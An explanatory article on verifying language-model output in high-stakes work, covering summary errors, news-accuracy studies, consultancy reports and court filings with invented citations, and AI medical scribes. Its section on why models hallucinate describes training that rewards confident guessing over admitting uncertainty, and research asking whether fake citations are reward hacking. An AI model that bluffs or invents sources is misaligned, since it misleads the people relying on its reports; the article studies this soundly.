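# Checking what language models write in high-stakes business use: invented content, conflicting outputs and reasoning that cannot be inspected

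## What it takes to check a summary

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes text in answer to a request. Companies, hospitals, law firms and public bodies use these models to summarize documents that their staff used to read in full, such as contracts, transcripts of medical visits, regulations and research papers. Somebody then has to decide whether to rely on the summary. This is difficult because models sometimes write statements that are false or have no basis in the document, and finding them can take most of the reading that the summary was meant to save. Using a second model does not settle whether the summary is right, because it may give a different account of the same document, and usually nobody has a correct answer to compare them with.

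### Two summaries of one loan agreement

In this invented example, a manufacturer has borrowed from a bank under a 40-page loan agreement. Clause 21, on page 26, caps the company's debt at 3.5 times its yearly earnings. Fourteen months after signing, the two sides agreed a two-page amendment, which includes a line changing "3.5" in clause 21 to "3.0". The company's treasurer gives both documents to two language models and asks each for a one-page summary. Model A's summary gives the limit as 3.5 times earnings, and Model B's gives it as 3.0. The company earns $20 million a year, so the limit is $70 million according to Model A and $60 million according to Model B. The company owes $64 million, which is well within the first limit but breaches the second.

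The unit to check is the *claim*, a single statement that can be true or false by itself. A sentence often contains several. According to Model B's summary, the company must keep its debt below 3.0 times earnings, this is tested every quarter, and the company has 30 days to correct a breach. Those are three claims, and a treasurer who confirms the first still doesn't know whether the third is true.

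A summary's *source* is the document, recording or data it represents, here the agreement and the amendment together. *Faithfulness* is whether an output matches its source, even if the source is wrong. Model A's 3.5 is unfaithful because the two documents, read together, set the limit at 3.0. If the treasurer had forgotten to upload the amendment, 3.5 would have been faithful but still wrong about the limit in force. *Factuality*, whether an output matches the world, is therefore a separate test. Suppose page 1 of the agreement lists a warehouse among the company's property, although the company had sold it before signing, and both summaries repeat this. Both would be faithful on that point but factually wrong, and comparing them with the agreement would not reveal the error.

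Model B's 30 days are a different sort of error, because neither document gives the company any time to correct a breach. This is a *hallucination*, content that a model presents as fact although the source does not support it or the thing does not exist. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey of the research by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), uses the term more broadly, to include content that is factually incorrect or logically contradictory. On a broad reading, Model A's 3.5 is a hallucination too, since the source taken whole does not support it. But a person who checks the 3.5 by searching for it will find clause 21, which seems to confirm the claim, whereas a search for the 30 days finds nothing to support them.

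The last kind of error is *omission*, where the summary leaves out something in the source that the reader needed. The amendment also bars the company from paying dividends while its debt is above 2.5 times earnings. The debt is now 3.2 times earnings and the treasurer is planning a dividend, but neither summary mentions the bar.

Comparing the two summaries shows that they give different figures for the limit, but not which figure is right. It also shows that only one summary mentions a 30-day period, which Model B could have invented or Model A could just as easily have left out. The comparison does not flag the warehouse or the dividend bar, because the summaries agree on both.

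### Why the errors do not show

A vague or muddled passage in a colleague's memo often suggests that the colleague did not follow the document at that point, but model output rarely offers such hints. The sentence about the 30 days reads as smoothly as the sentences around it, and polish may even mislead the reader. In May 2026 Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, published the results of testing four of them on more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news topics. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, Forum found that the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors. Forum graded the answers with its own AI model, so the finding depends on how accurately that model grades.

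Omissions are harder still to find. The treasurer can test a claim in the summary by looking up one clause, which takes a few minutes. To find an omission, she has to read the whole source and decide for each provision whether the summary should have included it. That depends on what the summary is for. For example, a treasurer planning a dividend needs to know about the dividend bar, but an insurer valuing the factory may not.

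Even looking up a clause can go wrong. The line in the amendment that changes the limit contains neither "debt" nor "earnings", so a search for either word will miss it. Linking each claim to a passage would help if people followed the links, but few news readers do. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that in the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, 4% of respondents in 27 markets said they always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. Those figures are not encouraging, although a treasurer with $64 million of debt has more reason to check than a news reader does.

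### 271 journalists, 3,000 answers

A large journalism study gives an idea of the labour involved. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, reports tests of the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two broadcasters that belong to or work with the EBU ran the tests in 18 countries and 14 languages. They all asked the same 30 questions, drawn from what their audiences search for ("Who is the Pope?", "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"), and some added their own.

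In all, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to the common questions and 353 to the others, or about 11 each. They rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it added its own slant, and whether it gave enough context for a non-expert to get a complete picture without being misled. Before starting, they received written and video briefings with examples distinguishing minor issues from significant ones. Project teams at the broadcasters then reviewed every issue a journalist had marked as significant, and a central team did a further review. The checking took this much work even though the questions were everyday ones and the journalists already knew the stories.

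They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the worst category, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Some of the errors were of a kind that could appear in a contract summary. Gemini said a change in British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the law banned their sale and supply. Copilot named Francis as the current Pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

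The journalists also described what the checking was like. Swiss reviewers checked a detailed ChatGPT answer on China's exports and could not find many of its figures in either cited source, which made it nearly impossible to tell true numbers from invented ones. Belgian reviewers opened nine links under a Perplexity answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico and found that the answer drew on only three. One of the others was a 2012 article on a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle wrote of "ceremonial citations", references that give an impression of research but do not support the statement.

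The BBC had run a smaller study of its own a few months earlier. Among answers graded by the BBC, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. The samples were modest, with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, but the drop is too large to be due to chance alone. The organisers had to settle the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer concerned developing stories, which the assistants handle worst. That would make the second round's results look better. But the BBC used paid versions of several assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, which probably made the second round's results look worse. Some real improvement seems likely, but its size is unclear.

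None of these percentages is an error rate for business documents. The study tested news questions, and the assistants had to find their own material on the web, whereas a model summarising a loan agreement has the text in front of it. Sourcing problems, which dominated the results, mostly disappear when the model works from one supplied document. The context category comes closest to the treasurer's missing dividend bar. The amount of skilled human attention needed to find the errors does carry over to business documents.

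The EBU said in its press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, it called for AI companies to answer for the accuracy of AI-generated news. Advanced Television's report on that call, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still gave the October 2025 figures, which suggests that no second international round had been published by then. Forum AI's newer study found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, but it covered a different set of chatbots and questions and was graded by machine, so it cannot serve as a follow-up to the EBU's research.

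### What the check costs

Whether a model's summary is worth having comes down to a comparison. It saves money only if

*cost of the summary + cost of checking it + expected loss from errors that the check misses < cost of doing the work by hand.*

The expected loss is the chance that a harmful error remains in the summary, multiplied by what such an error costs. The figures here are invented, like the loan agreement. A lawyer who charges $200 an hour needs three hours to read the agreement and the amendment and write the summary, which comes to $600. The model's summary costs $5. An error that reaches a decision costs the company $20,000 on average, and 10% of unchecked summaries contain such an error. Comparing each claim with its clause takes half an hour and lowers that rate to 4%, with most of the remaining errors being omissions. Reading both documents in full against the summary takes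 two and a half hours and lowers the rate to 0.5%.

| Check | Summary | Checking | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 | $0 | 10% × $20,000 = $2,000 | $2,005 |
| Each claim against its clause | $5 | $100 | 4% × $20,000 = $800 | $905 |
| Full reading of the source | $5 | $500 | 0.5% × $20,000 = $100 | $605 |
| Work by hand | – | – | – | $600 |

On these numbers, using the model never saves money. The full check comes within $5 of the cost of doing the work by hand, but it repeats nearly all of the lawyer's work. The table assumes that the lawyer makes no mistakes. If she also misses a costly error once in 200 documents, the work by hand costs $700 and the fully checked summary saves $95, which is still a small saving, worth less than half an hour of her time.

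If an error costs $1,000 instead of $20,000, the unchecked summary comes to $105, the half-hour check to $145 and the full check to $510. Using the summary unchecked is then the cheapest option, and it is sensible for a note that only helps someone decide whether to open the document.

The one-in-ten rate of costly errors affects the table's results more than any other figure, and it is also the hardest to obtain. If only one unchecked summary in a hundred contained a costly error, skipping the check would cost $205 even at the higher stakes, and using the model would easily be cheaper. (This rate is per summary; a much smaller rate per claim can add up to it over a document.) You can't take the rate from a published average, because error rates vary widely between questions. In tests of the same assistants over the same weeks, the EBU and BBC found significant issues, leaving aside sourcing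 problems, in 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war.

So a company has to measure the error rate on its own documents, with full checks. To be 95% confident that fewer than one summary in a hundred contains a costly error, its lawyers would need to check about 300 and find none. At $500 each, the checks would cost $150,000, while writing the same 300 summaries by hand would have cost $180,000. The bigger obstacles are that few companies have 300 similar loan agreements, and that the product may change before the lawyers finish checking. By the time the EBU and BBC published their results, the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o, the model they tested, to GPT-5. Programs that automatically compare claims with the source could reduce the cost of checking, to the extent that they are accurate.

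### Why models write things that are not so

The expense of checking may last, because there are reasons to doubt that the next model will be free of these errors. The best-known argument comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025). The paper begins with a small experiment in which the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

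Their explanation has two parts, matching the two stages in which developers build a model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to reproduce the patterns of a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this leads to errors even if every sentence in the collection is true. They do it by turning the model into a classifier. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. How often this classifier goes wrong sets a floor under how often the model will write errors:

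*err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ*

Here *err* is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and *err_iiv* is the share of statements that the classifier puts in the wrong class ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones, which is tiny for facts such as birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text at that threshold, and the researchers argue that pretraining keeps it small. If a birthday never occurred in the training text, the classifier has no pattern to learn and can do little better than guess at random. Its error rate is then near one half, and the formula gives an error rate near one for the model.

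If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, and the same holds for other arbitrary facts of this kind. Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an early form of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They also noted that later training can reduce hallucination but makes the model's probabilities less accurate.

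The second part of the explanation is the later training, in which developers refine the model and measure their progress on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right will average 0.1 points per question by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy on such a test. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and abstaining would be better. Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who bluff in an exam. They propose changing how the main tests are marked, because a few extra tests for hallucination will not outweigh all the others that reward bluffing. Human graders may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people whose ratings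 steer the later training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

The result about birthdays seems to apply less directly to a summary, because it concerns facts that a model has to retrieve from its training, and the debt limit is in the documents. But a model can still make mistakes about text it has been given. The same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three; the correct answer is one. The argument about marking seems to carry over more directly. If Model A's summary had warned that the amendment might alter clause 21, that would have been very useful to the treasurer, but a test that marks the debt limit right or wrong gives no credit for such a warning.

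*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that goes further than Kalai and colleagues, showing that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. The proof does not establish how often a given model will get loan agreements wrong. The SHS paper also cites more hopeful evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, with probabilities that match their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice questions. If so, some of the information the treasurer lacks exists inside the model but does not appear in its output.

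Kalai and colleagues name two causes of invented content, that the model cannot retrieve the fact and that its training rewards it for answering anyway. They analyse the training objective but do not separate the two causes by experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises this point as a complement to their work, not a correction, and proposes separating the causes by comparing questions about real but obscure things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either sort, but the honest response differs between them. Which cause dominates matters to anyone buying a summarising tool. If it is inability, giving the model the full document should remove most inventions. If it is the reward for answering, a model with both documents in front of it may still supply 30 days that the bank never granted.

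## Invented sources in consultancy reports and court filings

Only someone who has the loan agreement can show that Model B made up its 30 days. An invented footnote in a published report is easier to expose, because it names a book, a judgment or a web page that anyone can look for. Some of the best-documented hallucinations in professional work are therefore in published reports and court filings. Between October 2025 and November 2026, outside readers found false or unsupported citations in reports from Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC and Accenture.

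### Five firms in thirteen months

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report by Deloitte on the computer systems that automatically penalise welfare recipients. The report cost 440,000 Australian dollars (US$290,000). Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that it cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of constitutional law there. He had never heard of the book, and its title suggested a subject outside her field. He found up to 20 errors, including references to nonexistent papers and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, and told the press. In October Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, according to *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, an Associated Press story published by Castanet.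 The corrected version dropped the quotation and disclosed that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, a commercial service that runs OpenAI's models. Deloitte did not answer when AP asked whether AI had caused the errors.

In November the Independent, a Canadian news outlet, found false citations in a 526-page health workforce plan Deloitte had written for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador for nearly C$1.6 million. Paoli (2025) reports in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that the plan used made-up papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses and listed real researchers as authors of work they had not done. One of them, the nursing professor Gail Tomblin Murphy, had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors. Deloitte Canada said it had used AI "selectively" to support a small number of research citations, but not to write the report. The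 firm said it was correcting the citations and stood by its recommendations.

The Australian department also said that the corrections left the recommendations unchanged. That may be true, since a review of computer systems presumably depends more on the systems than on law professors' books, but it would also mean the cited sources did little to support the recommendations. Rudge made the same point when he called his colleagues' works "tokens of legitimacy", cited but not read. He thought the invented quotation was more serious, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law. In the Canadian plan, a cost-effectiveness analysis relied on a nonexistent paper, so someone would have to redo the analysis to know whether the result holds.

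EY Canada's *Points of Attack*, a 44-page report of late 2025 on fraud in loyalty schemes, was marketing for the firm's cybersecurity business. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, checked the report's sources in *Chasing the Hallucinations* and found that almost all the web addresses were broken or fake. Raconteur reports that GPTZero counted 16 nonexistent sources out of 27, and another four that "may not exist online". The report's figures also contradicted each other. The executive summary valued all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and put the unused share at 30–50%, but page 10 valued the unused points alone at $200 billion, which would require a total of at least $400 billion. EY, which advises clients on AI governance, took the report down in May 2026. According to The Indian Express, EY said that it was reviewing how it came to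 publish the report and that the work was not connected to any client project.

In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report it had published eight months earlier on *agentic AI*, meaning software that carries out tasks with little supervision. The report contained short case studies of organisations in many countries. The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service (NHS), Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all told the Financial Times that the descriptions of their AI use were wrong, as Constantin (2026) reports in *KPMG pulled its AI report*. GPTZero judged that only five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to a real source. KPMG said that it expected its people to validate content and verify sources, in a statement printed in The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*.

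In July GPTZero examined four reports by PwC Middle East in the third investigation of its *Chasing the Hallucinations* series. It found only four citations that met its definition of an AI-invented reference, but many claims that the cited pages did not support. One report described a system called Citizen Pulse and said that Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia used it. None of the cited pages mentioned the system, and the Danish and Australian footnotes led to the home pages of government portals. PwC's Australian firm had run surveys under the same name between 2018 and 2023, so the product may not be entirely invented, but those surveys do not match the system in the report.

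The latest case, in November 2026, concerns a year-old report on AI in African farming by Accenture and researchers at IE University in Madrid. GPTZero rejected 15 of its 89 sources. According to *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen*, on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, one was an article in the *East African Journal of Digital Development*, a journal that two large research databases do not list. The report also ranked Ghana 47th in a 2023 index of governments' readiness for AI, but the index ranks it 141st. Cawley (2026) covers the same case in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*. Accenture blames human error, says there is no evidence of AI hallucination, and is correcting the report.

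### What the firms admitted

GPTZero gains customers when people worry about false citations, so it matters which of its findings others have confirmed. Others have often confirmed its reports that a claim is untrue. Four organisations, each well placed to know, rejected what KPMG had written about their operations. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* says the Financial Times verified the errors, and eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* says the newspaper also verified the PwC findings. Anyone can also look up Ghana's place in the index.

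Some of the findings that a source does not exist are less certain. GPTZero marked several of EY's sources as hallucinated because their web addresses did not work, but it acknowledged that the publisher of one may have removed the article. The company says its tool catches 99 of every 100 flawed citations but raises more false alarms because it flags anything it cannot verify online. One of its employees checked the EY results by hand. The figure of 16 of 27 is therefore a careful estimate by an interested party, and EY has not published its own count.

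It is less certain whether AI caused the errors. Deloitte acknowledged using AI for both of its reports. For KPMG, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) records that nobody has confirmed which system was used or how much. GPTZero argues that the pattern of mistakes points to AI, because 40 of the 45 titles KPMG cited were wrong, mostly loose paraphrases of real ones, and a person copying titles from web pages would be unlikely to paraphrase nearly all of them. A web address in one of the PwC reports contains the tag "utm_source=chatgpt.com". This is better evidence than style, though it shows only that somebody reached the page through ChatGPT. For Accenture, Dagens PS reports that GPTZero itself said its analysis does not prove that AI wrote the text.

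The scores from GPTZero's text detector deserve the least weight. Two accounts of its score for EY's report differ on what the number means. Raconteur reports that the detector gave a 72% chance that AI had written the whole report. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* quotes a news release, sent out for GPTZero by a communications firm, which said the report "was 72% AI-generated", meaning that AI had written 72% of it.

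For a client deciding whether to act on a report, an error matters more than its origin. Accenture's Ghana figure is wrong by 94 places, whether a person or a language model produced it.

### Three questions about a footnote

A citation check has to answer three questions:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it contain what the author attributes to it?
3. Does that content support the claim?

KPMG's claim about the NHS shows why checking that a source exists is not enough. Its footnote cited a November 2024 item called "AI Solutions for Lung Cancer Diagnosis". GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* instalment on KPMG could not find that title, but did find a real announcement that Greater Manchester was leading a national roll-out of AI to speed up lung cancer diagnosis. Someone checking only whether the source existed might have corrected the title and moved on. But the announcement does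 not mention AI agents, the subject of KPMG's report, or support the report's broader claims about the NHS. Consultancies often cite selectively, so KPMG may have meant the footnote to show only that the NHS uses AI in diagnosis. The announcement does support that narrower point, but it gives no reason to believe that the NHS uses AI agents.

Other footnotes cited real sources that did not support the report's claims. The report credited Verbund, an Austrian electricity company, with using AI agents to manage household energy, but the cited press release was about Qurrent, a Swedish start-up in which Verbund's venture capital arm had invested. The source cited for KPN, a Dutch telecoms company, does describe "agents", but they are human employees. A word search would have found a match, so catching the error required someone to read the passage and understand what KPMG was claiming.

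GPTZero graded KPMG's citations on whether a real source matched them, and then graded the matching sources on whether they supported the text. Putting its two lists together gives this table:

| GPTZero's verdict on the citation | Source supports the text | Supports it in part | Does not support it | Not graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Unsure (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
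| Hallucination (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Too vague to identify (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

In this table, "hallucination" means that the title, author or date was wrong in a way GPTZero considers typical of AI, even if GPTZero could still suggest a likely match. Six of the 16 citations with that label led to sources that supported the text. Of the five citations GPTZero accepted as accurate, only one led to a source that fully supported the text. The numbers are small and some of the grades are debatable. One source failed because its footnote seemed to be two paragraphs too late, and another got only partial credit because it was of poor quality. Still, removing the flagged citations and keeping the accepted ones would have done little to improve the report's accuracy.

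Checking whether a source exists usually takes one search, but finding out what it contains means reading it, and judging whether that supports the claim takes some knowledge of the subject. Consultancies make even the search hard because they tend to give a short title, a publisher and a year with no web address. Neither GPTZero's software nor its expert could identify the document cited in 12 of KPMG's 45 footnotes. It seems fair to count such a footnote as a failure, since it leaves the reader with no document to check.

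EY's report mostly cited sources that do not exist, while KPMG's and PwC's more often cited real sources that do not support their claims. GPTZero suspects that somebody at KPMG asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using agentic AI, and that the tool supplied them whether or not the pages it found contained any. This is a guess about a tool that nobody outside KPMG has identified. If the guess is right, the model invented content even though it had real documents to work from, as one would expect if its training rewards it for answering.

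### Real cases, wrong answers

Legal research offers a better test of whether giving a model real documents solves the problem. Vendors of legal databases sell assistants that use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a program searches real cases and statutes and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested three such products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. They registered their plan before starting. They graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

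The products hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), which summarises the study published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025. They did better than GPT-4, a general-purpose model tested for comparison. The rates cover more than invented cases because the study defines hallucination broadly. A search can return a real case from the wrong state, or one that a higher court has since overruled, and a model can present the losing side's argument as the court's decision. Each of those answers would link to a real judgment. The researchers also included questions built on false premises, so the rates do not represent ordinary research.

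The Stanford study's error rates of 17% and 33% are for 2024 products and should not be quoted for their successors. Court records show that the problem has not gone away. *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) reviews incidents up to mid-December 2025 and lists the AI tools of Westlaw (Thomson Reuters' database) and LexisNexis among those named, along with ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude. These records cannot give a newer error rate, because most incidents do not identify a tool and nobody knows how many searches went well.

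### Nine days in April

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court in the Prince Global Holdings case. Nine days later Andrew Dietderich, co-head of its restructuring practice, wrote to the judge to apologise. According to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026), the motion contained fabricated or incorrect citations and misquoted authorities, and he attached a list of them. The firm had rechecked all its other filings in the case and found no further errors that it attributed to AI. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm had not followed its own rules for using AI and had not properly reviewed the citations.

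Sullivan & Cromwell learned of the errors from its opponents' lawyers, Boies Schiller Flexner, according to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. KPMG's report was public for eight months before its withdrawal, and Accenture's for a year before GPTZero examined it.

Much of that difference arises because opposing lawyers are paid to find weaknesses in a motion, and a nonexistent case is about as serious a weakness as they could find. Legal citations are also easy to check. "171 F.4th 920" means page 920 of volume 171 in the fourth series of the Federal Reporter, so a reader can look up the page and see whether the case is there. A consultancy's client has nobody in the opposing lawyer's role. The staff who commissioned the report may be pleased with its conclusions, and checking the footnotes is rarely anyone's job. Rudge caught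 the Australian errors because he happened to know the work of the people cited, and because the department had put the report on its website. A report that a company commissions for its own board may never have such a reader, so the known consultancy cases are probably a small part of the total.

Courts can also punish lawyers who cite invented cases. In the best-known early case, Mata v. Avianca, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, they had cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court challenged them, they produced copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge punished them less for the original mistake than for standing by it. Fines are still small. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a case in which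 the judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and required a three-hour course on using AI in legal work, but still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers charge up to $3,000 an hour, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *埃森哲报告被曝存在虚假引用案例，公司否认系 AI 幻觉所致*, so either fine is less than one of them can charge for two hours' work. The same article reports that Pinsent Masons, a large British firm, has admitted to AI hallucinations in a document it filed at the High Court. Public naming probably deters such firms more than fines do.

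Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a public list of court cases involving material hallucinated by AI. He includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on such material, with a few exceptions where a court discussed the use of AI without confirming it. MPR News (2025) reported 206 cases in July 2025. By 17 May 2026 the list had 1,455, and by 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a software vendor that checked the page two days later. The list grew by about five entries a day between May and October, although some may be older cases that Charlotin found late.

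The list counts known cases, so it cannot show what share of filings contain invented ones. Many entries concern people who represented themselves. Charlotin suspects that he is missing a great many cases. The mix of errors probably also reflects which ones are easy to catch. Fabricated citations come first in the Social Science Space review, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations, but an opponent can establish in a minute that a case does not exist and may need an hour to show that a real one does not support the argument. A new court rule in one US state, quoted by UNC Law Library, requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", which, read narrowly, does not cover whether those authorities support the argument.

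A rate is easier to estimate in academic publishing, because databases index papers along with their references. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports a Columbia University study, published in The Lancet in May 2026, which found fabricated references in one of every 277 papers indexed in PubMed, a medical database, in the first seven weeks of the year. In 2023 it was one in 2,828. The same team examined 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing and found a smaller rise, from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026. Both studies counted references that do not exist, so their figures exclude real papers cited for things they do not contain.

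### How a false claim acquires a real source

EY's list of sources included a "Loyalty Economics Report (2022)" attributed to McKinsey, which never published such a report. GPTZero traced the reference to a post on Financial IT, an obscure British site, that had used nearly the same words and cited the same nonexistent report six months earlier. EY, one of the world's largest accounting firms, then published the claim of $200 billion in unused points under its own name.

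A Canberra Times article that referred to the report ran in more than 60 Australian newspapers. When GPTZero asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity how long it takes on average to detect loyalty fraud, all three cited EY. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper covered KPMG's report, and some of the coverage repeated its figure that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. The figure was 71% in KPMG's own survey of chief executives, published in the same month.

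After a step like this, looking up the source no longer reveals the invention. A writer who cites EY for the $200 billion is citing a real document that contained the figure. A chatbot that repeats the figure reports its source accurately, but the figure is still wrong. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, calls such errors "secondary hallucinations". Withdrawing the report removes the original page but not the newspaper articles, and it can leave later checkers with a dead link instead of evidence of the mistake.

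People also pass on errors without AI. Raconteur's article on these cases puts Deloitte's refund in Australia at A$440,000, but that was the price of the whole report.

The remedy is to trace a figure back to whoever measured it, which takes longer than opening one link. EY's report stated that 72% of loyalty programmes had reported theft or fraud. On page 6 it credited the figure to a 2019 post by Paystone, a payments company, and on page 11 to a 2020 summary by Forter, which sells fraud prevention. Both pages exist and contain the number. GPTZero traced it further and concluded that it probably came from a 2017 Ipsos survey. If so, a reader who stopped at either page would have thought the figure was two or three years newer than it was.

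## Clinical notes written from conversations

Hospitals and general practices now use *AI scribes*, products that listen to a medical visit and draft the note the doctor would otherwise type. The signed note goes into the patient's record, where clinicians who were not in the room rely on it. Unlike a reader checking a footnote, a doctor who doubts a line in the note may have nothing to look up, because the source of that line is a conversation.

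### From the conversation to the signature

A phone or computer records the visit. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a note under headings such as history, examination and plan. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. Each of these steps can introduce errors.

The recording misses whatever nobody says aloud, such as a lump that the doctor feels but doesn't mention. It may capture a patient's tone of voice, but a transcript usually won't. In HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026), Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist in California, says that how manic patients speak matters more than their words, and that his employer's scribe captures this poorly.

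Speech recognition can confuse two drugs with similar names or get a negative wrong. TechTarget gives the example of mistaking "do" for "don't". The language model receives only the transcript, so its note can match the transcript and still contradict what the patient said.

The language model can also add errors of its own. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, and two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls. In one call the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note has an examination section describing the rash. The scribe had recorded what was said on the phone as something the clinician saw, and a later reader will probably give that more weight than the patient's account. In another consultation, two of the scribes recorded a treatment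 as given although the clinician had explicitly withdrawn it.

Unlike the treasurer with her loan agreement, the clinician who signs the note was present for the conversation, which helps her check the draft. But she may be reading it at the end of a full day, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### If nobody keeps the recording

A clinic has good reason to delete its recordings, because deleted recordings cannot leak. In September 2024, an unapproved transcription tool recorded staff at an Ontario hospital discussing patients in a meeting, then automatically sent the notes to current and former employees.

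Deleting the audio and transcript limits what anyone can check afterwards. With the audio, a reviewer can check every claim in the note that is based on what was said. With only the transcript, she can find what the language model invented or left out, but not speech recognition errors. With neither, the only check is the clinician's memory, which may be good on the day but is of little use six months later when another doctor queries a dose. A second AI scribe would not help, because it would need the audio too.

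Patients can also check the notes against their own memory of the visit, and some in England have caught serious errors. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes cases collected by Healthwatch England, which represents users of the public health service. In one, the scan result was "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, but the AI tool recorded that the patient had demyelination. An error rate can't be calculated from these individual reports, which include only errors that somebody noticed.

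### Thirteen thousand sentences

To measure a hallucination rate, researchers need conversations whose text they have kept. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) used transcripts of mock primary care consultations. GPT-4 wrote notes in 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, which gave 450 pairs of transcript and note. Most of the experiments varied the instructions or the workflow.

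Fifty doctors checked the notes, with two assigned to each note. They compared every sentence of the note with the transcript and marked it as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. They marked a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. They called an error major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

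| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors found | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

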